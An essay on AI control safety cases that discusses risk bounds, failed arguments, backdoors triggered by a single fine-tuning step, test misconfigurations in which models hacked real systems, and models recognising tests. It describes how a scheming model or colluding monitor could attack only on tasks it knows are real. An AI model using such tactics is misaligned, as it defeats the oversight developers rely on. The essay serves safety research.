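Bounding the rise in risk is much harder. A robot can move only so far in one step, so its designers can calculate how quickly the danger might increase. But a model could raise its success rate from 0.1% to nearly 100% in one step by switching to a different attack, even if its parameters, the safeguards and the tasks stayed the same. Limits on access and on the kinds of task might bound the increase for a fixed attack, as W and TV do. If the model can choose its attack, the developer would need to show that no available attack works much better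 than those it tested. This is equivalent to bounding the search gap and showing that the slack isn't far below zero.

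## Errors that a larger margin does not cover

Even a carefully calculated bound on risk holds only if the argument behind it is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula that allows for a mistake in the argument. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

A safety case estimates P(X|A), the probability of a catastrophe X if the safety case's argument A is sound. The total risk also depends on how likely the argument is to be unsound, and how likely a catastrophe is in that case.

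Suppose a safety case estimates the risk at 0.1%, but its argument has a 5% chance of failing, and the risk is 10% if it fails. The total risk is 0.1% × 0.95 + 10% × 0.05, or about 0.6%, which is six times the reported figure. If the developer adds a tenfold margin inside the argument, the reported risk falls to 0.01%, but the total falls by only about 14%, to 0.51%, because most of the risk comes from the chance that the argument fails, which the margin does not reduce.

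Some margins also help when the argument fails. If the developer got its tenfold reduction by cutting the model's access to dangerous systems, that might also have halved the 10%, and the total would fall to 0.26%. If it got the reduction by fitting its safeguards more closely to the attacks in the test, the total would probably stay near 0.51%.

The correction matters most when the reported risk is tiny. In an example from Ord and colleagues, a report estimates the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is, the total risk is just over one in a million. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) mentions a physicist who spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, which no human argument is reliable enough to support.

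A critic could object that doubt about an argument might lower the risk estimate as well as raise it. Ord and colleagues reply that when the reported risk is extremely low, practically any other value is higher. This reply is weaker for a control evaluation that reports a risk of 9%, because the evaluation might have overestimated the risk, for instance if the red team was far stronger than the model.

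The formula also helps to interpret Redwood Research's guess that a measured risk below 1% might really be 5% to 20%. If the model were certain to succeed whenever the evaluation failed, a 4% to 19% chance of the evaluation failing would produce those figures. If the model instead had a 50% chance of success in those cases, the evaluation would have to fail 8% to 39% of the time.

### Routes missing from the threat model

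A developer's threat model is its account of how harm could come about. A safety argument can fail because this account leaves something out.

In 1954 the American nuclear test Castle Bravo yielded 15 megatons, although its designers had predicted 4 to 8. Ord and colleagues explain that the designers understood the theory, but their model neglected the contribution of lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy. Fallout reached part of the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, one of whose crew died. The predicted range covered only uncertainty about the reactions that the designers had included, so preparing for 8 megatons would have seemed conservative but would not have been enough.

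Long arguments have more places for such mistakes. Before physicists at Brookhaven National Laboratory started a new particle collider, a safety analysis put the risk of creating a form of matter that could destroy the Earth below two in a billion per year. The analysis had about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%, more than a million times the two-in-a-billion bound.

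After the collider had been running for five years, two researchers found a gap in the safety analysis. It had treated the Earth's survival as evidence that natural collisions are harmless, but even if such collisions often destroyed planets, observers would only find themselves on planets that had survived. The corrected estimate of the risk was lower than the original, at less than one in a trillion per year. A failed argument doesn't always mean that a system is dangerous, but the laboratory had spent five years relying on reasoning that didn't support its conclusion.

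Control safety cases involve many judgements. If an argument has ten independent steps and each has a 1% chance of being wrong, there is about a 10% chance that at least one is wrong.

A route is missing when the model can cause a kind of harm that the test doesn't score, such as an attack on another company. Even a perfect red team will then report a low success rate. This problem is separate from the search gap, which concerns better attacks that lead to the outcome the test does score.

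Developers similarly overlooked risks from the tests themselves. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that a test environment can look low-risk because the companies in it are fictional. In one of the incidents, a model trying to break into a fictional company published malicious software on the open internet. Fifteen real systems ran the software in about an hour, and the model obtained credentials from a security company it had never targeted.

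Irregular, the evaluator that ran the tests, points out in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that most security systems protect an organisation from threats, while few tools protect third parties from an automated attacker inside that organisation. A developer that models only threats to itself could therefore miss much of the harm.

### Updates after the test

Developers often keep training a model after testing it, for example to adapt it to a customer's work. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) proves that tests of a model's inputs and outputs cannot guarantee how it will behave after even one more training step.

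The proof uses the fact that two models can give identical answers to every question and still respond differently to training. For example, a very small model might multiply its input by two adjustable numbers, u and v. The output equals the input if u and v are both 1, and also if u is 10 and v is 0.1, so no test of outputs can distinguish the two versions.

Training can distinguish them, because the effect of changing u depends on the size of v, and the reverse. Suppose a training step lowers each number by 0.01 times the other:

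u = 1, v = 1: the product becomes 0.99 × 0.99 ≈ 0.98

u = 10, v = 0.1: the product becomes 9.999 × 0 = 0

The balanced version's output falls by 2%, and the unbalanced version's output disappears.

In a real network, the layers contain tables of numbers called matrices. If W₁ and W₂ are two successive layers, inserting a matrix M and its inverse between them changes nothing about the answers:

W₂W₁ = (W₂M⁻¹)(MW₁)

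But the choice of M does change how the network responds to training. Bakman and colleagues show that someone could choose M so that a single training step, even on harmless examples, makes the network give a particular forbidden answer. A wider layer can hide more of these answers. In a summary of the work, they put the limit at one fewer than the layer's number of units.

They also trained language models to behave well before an update and badly after it. One model with 3 billion parameters initially responded safely to 95% of a set of harmful instructions. After one training step on 32 harmless examples, it responded safely to only 9%. The ordinary version of the model stayed at about 97%.

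These models were built deliberately, and Bakman and colleagues don't claim that ordinary training commonly produces anything similar. The failure also depended on which update was applied. When the 32 examples came from a set of mathematics problems, the share of safe responses fell only to 92%. A developer who tested that update would have found little wrong, and could then have triggered the failure with a different one.

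The result is less damaging to control evaluations than to tests of good behaviour. A control evaluation already assumes that the model is hostile, so an update that made it hostile wouldn't change the bound. An update that brought out a hidden skill at attacking could change it, and the proof allows for this, because the forbidden answers could be skilled attacks. Bakman and colleagues say a guarantee would have to examine how the model behaves after updates, among other things. The red team does some of this, because it trains its model as well as questioning it, but it learns only about the updates it tries.

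Small updates can also fall below the threshold of a retesting rule based on training compute. One step on 32 examples is far less than a 1.25-fold increase, let alone a fourfold one. A developer could instead repeat at least a short red-team exercise after every change to the model's parameters. It should do the same for its monitors, because an updated monitor may have blind spots that the tested one lacked.

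### Tests that did not run as described

In July 2026 Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity tests. It found that models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three outside organisations across six of those runs. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

Other developers had the same problem. Meta confirmed an incident that began when Irregular accidentally gave a model internet access (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI*). OpenAI disclosed that a misconfiguration at Irregular had affected tests of OpenAI's models. Google then confirmed three incidents from May, which Irregular said involved the same security issues as the other incidents (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*). Reuters'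 *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) distinguishes the configuration errors at Meta and Anthropic from the Hugging Face case, in which an agent exploited an unknown flaw to reach the internet.

These were tests of ability, but control evaluations depend on the same kind of set-up. Irregular says the incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations. That figure isn't the chance that a safety argument fails, because one configuration error can affect every run of a scenario even if only a few runs expose it. If a safety case relied on the model having no internet access, that assumption would be false even in the runs where the model never used the connection.

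An error in the set-up can make the measured risk too high or too low. Internet access might help the model and exaggerate its ability. But in five of the six runs that Anthropic found, the model looked for outside targets after it had trouble reaching the simulated one. If a broken connection caused the trouble and the test records the run as a failed attack, the model will look less capable than it is.

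A few broken episodes barely weaken a statistical bound. Suppose a developer runs 3,000 episodes without a successful attack, but in 300 of them a tool the attack needed was broken. The remaining 2,700 still support an upper bound of 0.11% on the attack success rate, compared with 0.1% for the full 3,000. If the tool was broken in all 3,000, the result gives no bound at all, although the measured rate is 0% in both cases. Running another 30,000 episodes on the same set-up wouldn't help. The developer would do better to switch off the safeguards, run an attack known to work, and check that it succeeds.

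Neither company knew about the open connection until the July review, although the earliest of Anthropic's incidents dates from April. An unnamed source told Sabin that the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on the test procedures and safeguards. Irregular typically has two or three days to finish a round of testing, which leaves little time for checks.

A set-up can also become wrong after someone has checked it. In one scenario, a fictional company had the same name as a real website, and Irregular missed the match in its initial review. Since people register new websites all the time, Irregular now wants to check the names again before each run.

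### Models that recognise tests

A test can also give the wrong result because the model recognises it as a test and behaves differently. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for scheming, and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that the rate at which a model recognised tests rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental OpenAI training run. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark that measures how reliably leading models recognise tests and how easy each test is to recognise.

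Recognition rates can understate or overstate how well a model distinguishes tests from real tasks. If researchers count only the cases in which a model writes that it is in a test, they will miss any recognition that it doesn't write down. But a model that labels 20% of tests as tests may also label 20% of real tasks as tests, in which case it can't tell them apart. Li and colleagues include transcripts from both tests and real use, which makes it possible to compare the two rates.

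Models can also mistake real use for a test. In the incident with the published software, Anthropic found that the model noted early on that its actions would be unacceptable on the real internet, but then decided it was in a simulation, partly because the systems showed a date in 2026. In the other five runs, the model eventually recognised that its target was real, but it continued anyway in four of them. Anthropic found these six runs because something had gone wrong, so they can't show how often models make either mistake.

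A developer that wants to learn about a model's own inclinations has a serious problem if the model can recognise that it is being tested. Redwood Research's *Behavioral red-teaming is unlikely to produce clear, strong evidence* considers a developer that searches for situations in which its model misbehaves, and deploys the model if it finds nothing alarming. Suppose the developer initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the model is scheming, and wants a test that stops 95% of schemers and passes 90% of harmless models. A harmless model would then be 0.90/0.05 = 18 times as likely to pass as a schemer, so a pass would lower the probability of scheming from 20% to about 1.4%.

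Redwood Research thinks that searching for bad behaviour might achieve a ratio of 2, which would lower the suspicion only to 11%, and doubts that it could achieve even a ratio of 10. Searching harder makes the results more difficult to interpret, because an aggressive enough search can probably make a harmless model misbehave too. Training the model on artificial examples may also teach it to distinguish them from real ones.

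A low recognition rate offers limited reassurance, because a schemer can behave well by default and attack only when it is sure that a task is real. Suppose 1% of real tasks contain something that testers could never fake, and the rest are indistinguishable from test tasks. An observer who sees one task, equally likely to come from the test or from real use, can identify its source only 50.5% of the time. But in a million real tasks, a schemer would have 10,000 opportunities to attack knowing that it wasn't being tested.

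Defenders of control evaluations point out that recognising the test matters much less once the red team has trained the model to attack, since the test no longer depends on the model's inclinations. Recognition might still affect how the model attacks, because a model that treats the consequences as unreal may take risks it would avoid in real use. The safeguards would then catch it more often in the test, and the measured attack success rate would be too low.

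The problem returns in full if the model resists the red team's training, for example by exploration hacking. A model that recognises the training as part of a test has a reason to resist it.

It also returns when a developer uses the model as part of the safeguards, for instance to monitor another copy's work, because the developer is then relying on the monitor's inclinations. Suppose the monitor catches 95% of attacks in the test, but can tell that 30% of real tasks are real and lets through every attack on those tasks. If attacks are spread evenly across all real tasks, its miss rate rises from 5% to 33.5%. If the other copy attacks only on that 30%, the monitor catches none of the attacks.

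Redwood Research suggests red-teaming such monitors throughout deployment, which makes it easier to obtain realistic inputs. It adds that a monitor can't escape detection by failing only rarely. A monitor that lets through one attack in 10,000 is almost useless to the attacker, because the developer would catch nearly all the others. The red team could also control the monitoring copy in the test, so that its inclinations no longer matter, but the monitor may then appear to have little value.

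### Lowering the chance that the argument fails

Defenders of control evaluations have several ways to deal with these errors. They work on different parts of the formula, as the earlier example shows:

| Change | Chance that the argument fails | Risk if it fails | Risk if it holds | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 10% | 0.1% | 0.60% |
| Tenfold margin inside the argument | 5% | 10% | 0.01% | 0.51% |
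| Red team that looks for missing threats | 4% | 10% | 0.1% | 0.50% |
| Monitoring that stops half of the harm after a failure | 5% | 5% | 0.1% | 0.35% |
| Second, independent argument for the same limit | 0.25% | 10% | 0.1% | 0.12% |

These effect sizes are invented, but they show why effort outside the original argument can be worthwhile. Lowering the chance of failure by one percentage point helps slightly more than the tenfold margin does.

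A red team can lower that chance if its job includes proposing new threats as well as attacking the safeguards. Ord and colleagues recommend having one group assess the risk and another act as devil's advocates, with repeated rounds of criticism. Irregular has set up an internal team to challenge its assumptions about security and containment. Such a team must be free to question what counts as harm, which systems the model can reach, and whether the test ran as planned. A team that may only look for better attacks on an approved list of targets reduces the search gap but leaves the threat model untested.

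Independent arguments can help even more. A 2008 safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, gave three reasons not to fear black holes it might create. Physicists expected them to decay almost at once. If they didn't, they should also keep their electric charge, and natural ones would then have got stuck in the Earth or other bodies, which have survived. If both expectations were wrong, the survival of very dense stars showed that any black holes would grow too slowly to matter. Each reason covers some of the cases in which the others fail.

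The last row of the table assumes that two arguments each have a 5% chance of failing and fail independently, so both fail only 0.25% of the time. If a shared cause makes both fail 2% of the time, the chance that both fail for any reason is about 2.1%, and the total risk is 0.31% instead of 0.12%. Tests of models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared such a cause in 2026. They all relied on one evaluator's set-up, so their results were not four separate confirmations that isolated testing was safe.

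Extra safeguards differ from extra arguments because a safeguard can still work, and so lower the risk, when the safety argument fails. When the model published malicious software, for example, the public registry's security system removed it, although the registry had no part in the test. Anthropic says the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the behaviour in all three incidents, but it had left them off to measure what the models could do. A new safeguard that relies on the same assumption as the others lowers the risk only if that assumption is correct.

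Developers can also test the safeguards outside their design basis. If the stated limit is 20,000 tasks a day, they could run the test at 30,000 and 40,000. If the attack success rate rises from 0.1% to 0.3%, exceeding the limit on a busy day is tolerable, but if it jumps to 50%, the developer needs a firm limit on the workload. Testing doesn't itself lower the risks, but good results can justify a wider design basis, which real use is less likely to exceed. Retesting after an update lowers the chance of failure more directly, because the argument then concerns the model that people are using.

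Monitoring during use mostly lowers the risk after the argument has failed, by giving the developer a chance to stop before the harm grows. It can also show that an assumption is false, so that the developer can correct the argument, and developers can plant test attacks among real tasks to look for false assumptions deliberately. But monitoring works badly for failures that are rare or fast. Irregular says its logs are full of suspicious activity because the models are supposed to be attacking something, and the incidents usually came hundreds of steps into a run. If 1 run in 10,000 contains a real incident, a detector that catches 99% of incidents and wrongly flags 1% of other runs will raise about 100 false alarms for each real incident it catches. If a test run takes only hours, staff sorting through those alarms may not reach the real one until the damage is done.

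## What backs the word "conservative" in published safety arguments

When a safety argument calls its evaluation conservative, a reader needs to know whether anyone has measured how far the evaluation overestimates risk, argued only that it does, or done neither. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, which Joshua Clymer and five co-authors published in May 2025, is a useful example because it lists the evidence for each claim. It concerns human misusers rather than a scheming model. A hypothetical developer wants to show that its safeguards stop an AI assistant from helping novices cause large-scale harm.

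### From red-team effort to risk

The red team tries to get the assistant to answer a set of harmful requests, and the developer records how long each member spends getting past the safeguards. An "uplift model" then converts these times into a level of risk, using experts' estimates of how many people attempt the harm each year, how long they persist, and how likely they are to succeed after a given amount of work.

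The calculation treats the safeguards as a delay. Let Q be the number of requests a misuser makes per week without safeguards, and E(r) the extra weeks needed to get r requests past them. Then

p_with(r/Q + E(r)) = p_without(r/Q)

where p is the chance of success after that much time, with or without the safeguards.

Suppose misusers make 10 requests a week and give up after 8 weeks. Without safeguards, their chance of success is 0.5% after 4 weeks and 2% after 8. If safeguards cause the red team to need an extra week for every 10 requests, a misuser slowed by the same amount gets only 40 answers in 8 weeks, and the chance of success falls from 2% to 0.5%. If real misusers need only half as much extra time, they get about 53 answers, and their chance of success is about 0.9% if it grows with the square of the time spent.

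The developer also subtracts the risk that would exist without the assistant. If that risk is 0.2%, the added risk is 0.7% instead of 0.3%, so a twofold error in the red team's time more than doubles the result.

The paper also simulates a sudden failure of the safeguards. In its example, the risk takes three months to pass the acceptable level, and the developer has promised to respond within one month, so the margin is a factor of three in time. But the paper describes the underlying calculation as "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters" and the one-month response time as arbitrary. It adds that a month would be too slow if someone could cause the harm within a few days.

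### The evidence for each claim

The table sorts the main claims of conservatism by the evidence that the safety case cites for them.

| Claim | Evidence cited | Backing |
|---|---|---|
| The red team is at least as capable as novices | Technical credentials, pay for success, no shares in the developer, equal or better resources and information | Directional |
| The red team may choose the order of requests | Real misusers have less choice | Directional |
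| The test safeguards are no stronger than the real ones | One known difference, which experts judge harmless | Directional only if the experts are right |
| The delay from account bans is not overstated | A separate red team, with experts allowing for illegal methods | Directional only if the experts allow enough |
| The requests are representative | Expert assessment | Asserted |
| The risk model's assumptions are conservative | Expert assessment | Asserted |
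| The risk model's parameters are conservative | Expert assessment | Asserted |
| The assumptions about a sudden failure of safeguards are conservative | Expert assessment | Asserted |

None of these claims is measured. Four cite only "expert assessment", and two others rely partly on experts' judgement. Expert judgement also supports a separate claim that the assistant adds significant risk only by helping novices along the one route to harm that the safety case covers. Because the developer is hypothetical, these entries are partly placeholders that a real developer would replace with its experts' reasoning. Readers could then check whether that reasoning established the sign or size of the slack.

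The evidence about the red team is the most detailed. Contractors receive a wage and a bonus for raising the estimated risk, and the developer drops those who do much worse than the others. Members of the public can take part too, but earn money only when they get a request answered. The developer doesn't train its safeguards on the red team's attacks, except through routine repairs it would also make in real use. These arrangements make it plausible that the red team is more capable than a novice, but they don't show by how much.

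The developer could measure some of this slack with little effort. The paper describes several ways to grade the red team's answers. In the most realistic version, red-teamers don't know the right answer in advance and are penalised heavily for submitting a wrong one. The version it uses has no penalty for wrong answers, which makes the task easier and the test more conservative. If comparable teams took 30 hours under the realistic rules and 20 hours under the easier ones, the grading would contribute about 10 hours of slack.

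The comparison between test and real safeguards depends more on experts. In real use, the developer repairs newly found weaknesses every 24 hours. In the test, it also makes repairs whenever a red-teamer has had three requests answered. These extra repairs make the test safeguards stronger, which would normally make the test less conservative.

The stated reason for the change is that a red-teamer who finds a weakness could use it to get every request answered at once, whereas a misuser has other work to do and, in the experts' view, can't benefit from more than three answers a day. The change does no harm if the experts are right, but the test would overstate the protection if misusers could use ten answers a day. Whether the test is conservative therefore depends on a judgement that the developer could test, for instance by having novices carry out a harmless project of similar difficulty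 and counting how many answers they use.

### Assumptions that "can be made conservative"

The uplift model rests on six assumptions, "some of which are false, but all of which can be made conservative". The second half means that a developer could make each assumption conservative, which is harder for some assumptions than for others.

One assumption is that a fixed number of people attempt the harm each year. This is probably false if a capable assistant encourages more people to try, but the developer can compensate by using a high enough number. Another assumption is that attempts are independent. If one misuser's success makes another's more likely, the harm will come in clusters. Expected values add whether or not events are related, so the expected number of successes rises only if individual misusers' overall chances of success rise, as they would if misusers shared a method that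 works.

Other assumptions are harder to correct. The model assumes that the assistant affects risk only through the time an attempt takes. If the assistant also helps misusers avoid a mistake that would have ended the attempt no matter how long they persisted, no estimate of time saved captures that benefit. The model also assumes that misusers make the same requests in the same order as they would without safeguards. Real misusers might switch to requests that the safeguards handle badly. A developer can raise the estimated risk to allow for both problems, but needs to know roughly how large they are.

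The authors consider their safety case "sufficiently conservative" overall, and warn that evaluations can be too conservative and burden companies unnecessarily. Neither remark includes a figure for how conservative the case is.

### Why human misusers are easier to compare

A developer can hire people who resemble the misusers it is worried about. The safety case defines a novice as someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. The developer could ask 30 such people and 30 contractors to attempt the same harmless stand-in requests. If the novices took a median of 25 hours per answer and the contractors took 10, the developer would have measured the contractors to be 2.5 times as fast.

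No comparable sample of scheming models exists, so the red team has to build a stand-in, which may hold back. People could hold back too, but paying them for each success gives them a reason not to. A novice's abilities also lie within a familiar range, whereas a model might be much worse than a contractor at one part of an attack and far better at another.

Even with people, having red-teamers who are more capable than novices on average isn't enough to make an evaluation conservative. Suppose the average red-teamer is two standard deviations more skilled than the average user, and skill varies equally in both groups. The best of 20 red-teamers will typically be about 3.9 standard deviations above the average user, but the best of 100,000 users will be about 4.4 above. Even if that user means no harm, they may publish a method that a novice can copy.

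*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* describes red-teaming that continues after release, with the red team searching the internet for attack methods and buying them on black markets so that it can learn from the most skilled users. A scheming model has no reason to publish its best attack, so a red team can't learn from it in the same way.

The safety case also has to show that the assistant behaves in use as it did in the test. Here the authors argue that the error is negligible, rather than claiming a safety margin to cover it. They say that a model with goals of its own would be unlikely to want to help novices cause this kind of harm, and that language models didn't seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to survive safety testing. The claim about faking was a judgement about the models of early 2025, and later models have become better at recognising tests.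 The claim about goals is specific to misuse and doesn't carry over to control evaluations, where the developer has to assume that the model does want the bad outcome.

### The manipulation framework

*Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (Dassanayake, Demetroudi and colleagues, July 2025) applies similar reasoning to a hostile model that a company uses internally. The model tries to persuade, deceive, bribe or threaten employees into helping it past the safeguards. The paper's framework lists the conditions under which a control evaluation would give an upper bound on the risk.

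One condition is that the safeguards work at least as well in real use as in the test. The company could meet it by leaving some of the real safeguards out of the test, or by giving the model extra ways of interacting with people in the test. Either method supports the claim that the test does not overstate how well the safeguards work, provided that the rest of the test matches real use. The company could measure how much the test understates them by repeating it with the missing safeguards in place.

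Another condition is that the people in the test are at least as easy to manipulate as the most susceptible employee. This is hard to meet because a hostile model can choose its target. Suppose 10 of a company's 2,000 employees are unusually susceptible. If the company tests 100 volunteers from a similar population, there is a 61% chance that none is as susceptible as those 10 (0.995¹⁰⁰). Volunteers may also be more suspicious because they know they are in a study. For blackmail and bribery, where a realistic test on people might be unethical, the researchers suggest using another AI system as the target. This would require evidence that the system is at least as easy to manipulate as a person.

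The red team must also attack at least as skilfully as the model could. Dassanayake and colleagues suggest giving it private information about the safeguards or the targets. They accept that this condition will become hard to justify once models are about as capable as human experts.

Finally, the company must either extrapolate conservatively from the test to real use or have a "sufficient" safety margin. But a company can't tell whether its margin is sufficient without estimating how much worse the safeguards might do in real use than in the test, and the framework doesn't give a method for this.

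It does give example numbers elsewhere. A company might show that a model can't manipulate people by establishing, with 99% confidence, that its success rate is below 0.1% on each test task. That would take about 4,600 independent attempts per task without a success (ln 100 / 0.001), and realistic attempts need human participants. The paper also gives an example limit of one in a million per year on the chance that a model copies its own parameters to an outside computer. If every successful manipulation led to such copying, a model with a 0.1% success rate would meet the limit only if it made at most about one attempt every thousand years. A company would therefore need evidence that its other safeguards stop nearly all successful manipulations from leading to copying.

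### Anthropic's risk reports

In 2024 Anthropic wrote that a safety case should be a clear and checkable argument, "ideally a bound on the probability of catastrophe". The risk reports it has published since state their main conclusions in words rather than as numerical bounds. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* assessed the risk that the company's summer 2025 models would act on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe, and rated it "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.6 the same rating in almost the same words in February 2026, according to NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception*.

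The rating covered Claude Opus 4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which were released about nine months apart. Readers can't tell from the wording whether the risk stayed the same in that time or rose from 0.01% to 0.1%. They also can't tell how large an error would change the conclusion. In the earlier example, a 5% chance that the argument was unsound raised the risk from 0.1% to 0.6%, and readers would disagree about whether 0.6% is still very low.

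NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Drops Claude Risk Report Days After Its AI Safety Chief Resigns* reports that Anthropic found no sign of consistent hidden goals in Opus 4.6, using audits, simulated tests and research on the model's internals. The company acknowledged that the model might still misbehave on rare occasions in particular circumstances. It expected narrowly targeted bad behaviour, such as a hidden trigger that someone had planted through the training data, to be especially hard to catch. These caveats identify where the assessment could be wrong, but they don't show that its conclusion has a large enough margin to cover the error.

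One of Anthropic's choices was conservative in the sense of erring toward caution. Opus 4.6 was close to the threshold that the company's policy sets for models that can do AI research by themselves. Anthropic applied the stricter scrutiny without arguing over whether the model had crossed it. This protects against classing the model too low, but it doesn't make the tests that followed more conservative.

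According to a review by METR (2025), Anthropic also argued in the pilot report that its assessment would hold for later models within a stated scope. The scope works like a design basis, and it has to be narrow enough that a model inside it can't be much more dangerous than the ones Anthropic assessed.

Another METR (2026) review covers the part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report on AI systems automating research and development. Anthropic also argued there that the catastrophic risk from Opus 4.6 and its less capable models was "very low". This description gives readers no numerical margin to subtract from a measured success rate.

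### OpenAI's guidelines

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reports that a model built for long tasks failed in new ways during limited internal use, and that the tests before deployment had not captured these failures. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from what it had learned, and began monitoring whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access. The failures are direct evidence of generalisation error in a developer's own tests, but they don't give a value for the transfer gap because they concerned what the model did unprompted rather than how often a forced attack succeeded.

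In September 2026, after the Hugging Face attack and other incidents, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. It said that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally these would be full safety cases, which OpenAI called an "aspirational north star". OpenAI acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because each new level of ability brings new complexity.

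Some of the guidelines depend on quantities without giving values for them. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that developers should track how often models recognise tests and set "specific blocking thresholds", and that live monitoring should have "high recall", meaning it should catch most misaligned actions. The article gives no figure for either. If a model took 2,000 misaligned actions, monitoring with 90% recall would miss about 200 and monitoring with 99.9% recall would miss about 2, yet a developer could describe either as high-recall.

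Other guidelines are easier for an outsider to check. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report, says several senior managers should review the safety case and each should be able to veto the training run. It also says the run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time. An auditor could confirm that a run paused when it should have without agreeing with OpenAI about the size of any risk.

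The guidelines apply only to training with reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, covers released models and, for risks from getting around oversight, some models used internally. A margin that OpenAI set under one document would not automatically apply under the other, even though the same model is first trained and then used.

By November 2026, OpenAI had gone further in containing models during training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company now considers it responsible to train frontier models without live internet access. The company requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release. It also has teams of its strongest models continuously try to reach the internet, break out of their restricted environments, or communicate with agents they are supposed to be isolated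 from.

Using the strongest models as attackers avoids one source of negative slack, because a copy of the contained model has the same skills as the original, though it still has to try its best. The attackers may also fall behind the contained model as training continues. The company says it evaluates at each stage whether its combined protections are "sufficient", but that word alone doesn't show how much extra ability they could withstand.

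Its reviews can still change decisions. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after the model did worse than its predecessor on tests of deception and of staying within the limits of a task. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thought the new guidelines would be a great improvement if OpenAI fully carried them out, but didn't know whether they would be enough.

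### What outside reviewers can see

METR agreed with the conclusion of Anthropic's pilot report after seeing much more evidence than the public did. According to METR's full review (METR, 2025), Anthropic supplied an unredacted version of the report and an internal team's draft review, answered questions in writing, and let METR interview key employees. For the Opus 4.6 report, METR (2026) received answers to more than two dozen questions and five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version. METR's own time-horizon measurements also influenced its view of what the models could do.

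This makes it harder for an outsider to tell which of a developer's claims are backed by measurements, because a claim that the public report only asserts might have a measurement behind it in one of the missing passages. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) tries to identify which of its conclusions rely on evidence that isn't public, so that readers know which ones they can't check.

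Anthropic also revised its Opus 4.6 report during the review process, publishing it on 11 February 2026 and sending METR a changed version on 3 March. METR (2026) reviewed both versions, listed the differences, and expected the public version to change accordingly.

However, outside review has not been routine. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) notes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an external review of the company's August 2026 report but didn't. The report covered events only up to 15 July, which thezvi thought was now a long delay. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, also by thezvi, points out that Anthropic had promised in version 3.0 of its policy to "work towards a practice of" seeking comprehensive public reviews.

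In October 2026, METR questioned the method of a risk report but still agreed that the risk was low, according to a heading in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. A reviewer can doubt a report's method and still accept its conclusion for other reasons, such as a large gap between what the models can do and what a catastrophe would require. But the conclusion then depends on those reasons, and a reader would need to know whether they will still apply to the next model.

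Reviewers' access improved later that month, when Anthropic gave six METR employees access to its systems broadly comparable to its own risk assessment teams'. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that METR may publish its assessments without prior approval, subject to limited redactions for matters such as customer data and details of how the models are built.

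Access can also let reviewers replace an assumption in a risk report with a measurement. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, the estimate drew on staff interviews and about 11 weeks of work with internal data. A safety margin based on the previous year's speed would last about half as long as expected.

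METR's researchers disagreed among themselves on some points, and Anthropic's redactions limited how precisely they could report their estimates. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own but that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the company's research. He said Anthropic would publish its own analysis.

The reviews also depend heavily on one organisation. METR doesn't accept payment for this work, though the companies give it access to their models. It reviewed Anthropic's 2025 and 2026 reports, and its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. If METR overlooks something in how it thinks about these risks, all its reviews could have the same gap, much as four developers' tests shared Irregular's set-up.

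### Judgement calls

Clymer worked on both the misuse safety case and a sketch of one for control. In Redwood Research's *Takeaways from sketching a control safety case*, he concludes that evaluating control takes many judgement calls, at every stage. Evaluators have to decide how the red team may modify the model, whether harmless stand-ins resemble real attacks, and how to turn the red team's results into a risk estimate. Even the choice of tasks depends on which attacks they have in mind, because a test can't show whether a model could misuse a type of file that none of its tasks contain.

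He doubts that experiments can settle all these questions, but he keeps working on safety cases because he has found no better way to make steady progress on how to evaluate safety. He thinks every frontier AI company and relevant government institution should have at least one person doing this work or collaborating closely with someone who is. He also worries that developers could waste time on unimportant details, and he doubts that regulators will use safety cases effectively.

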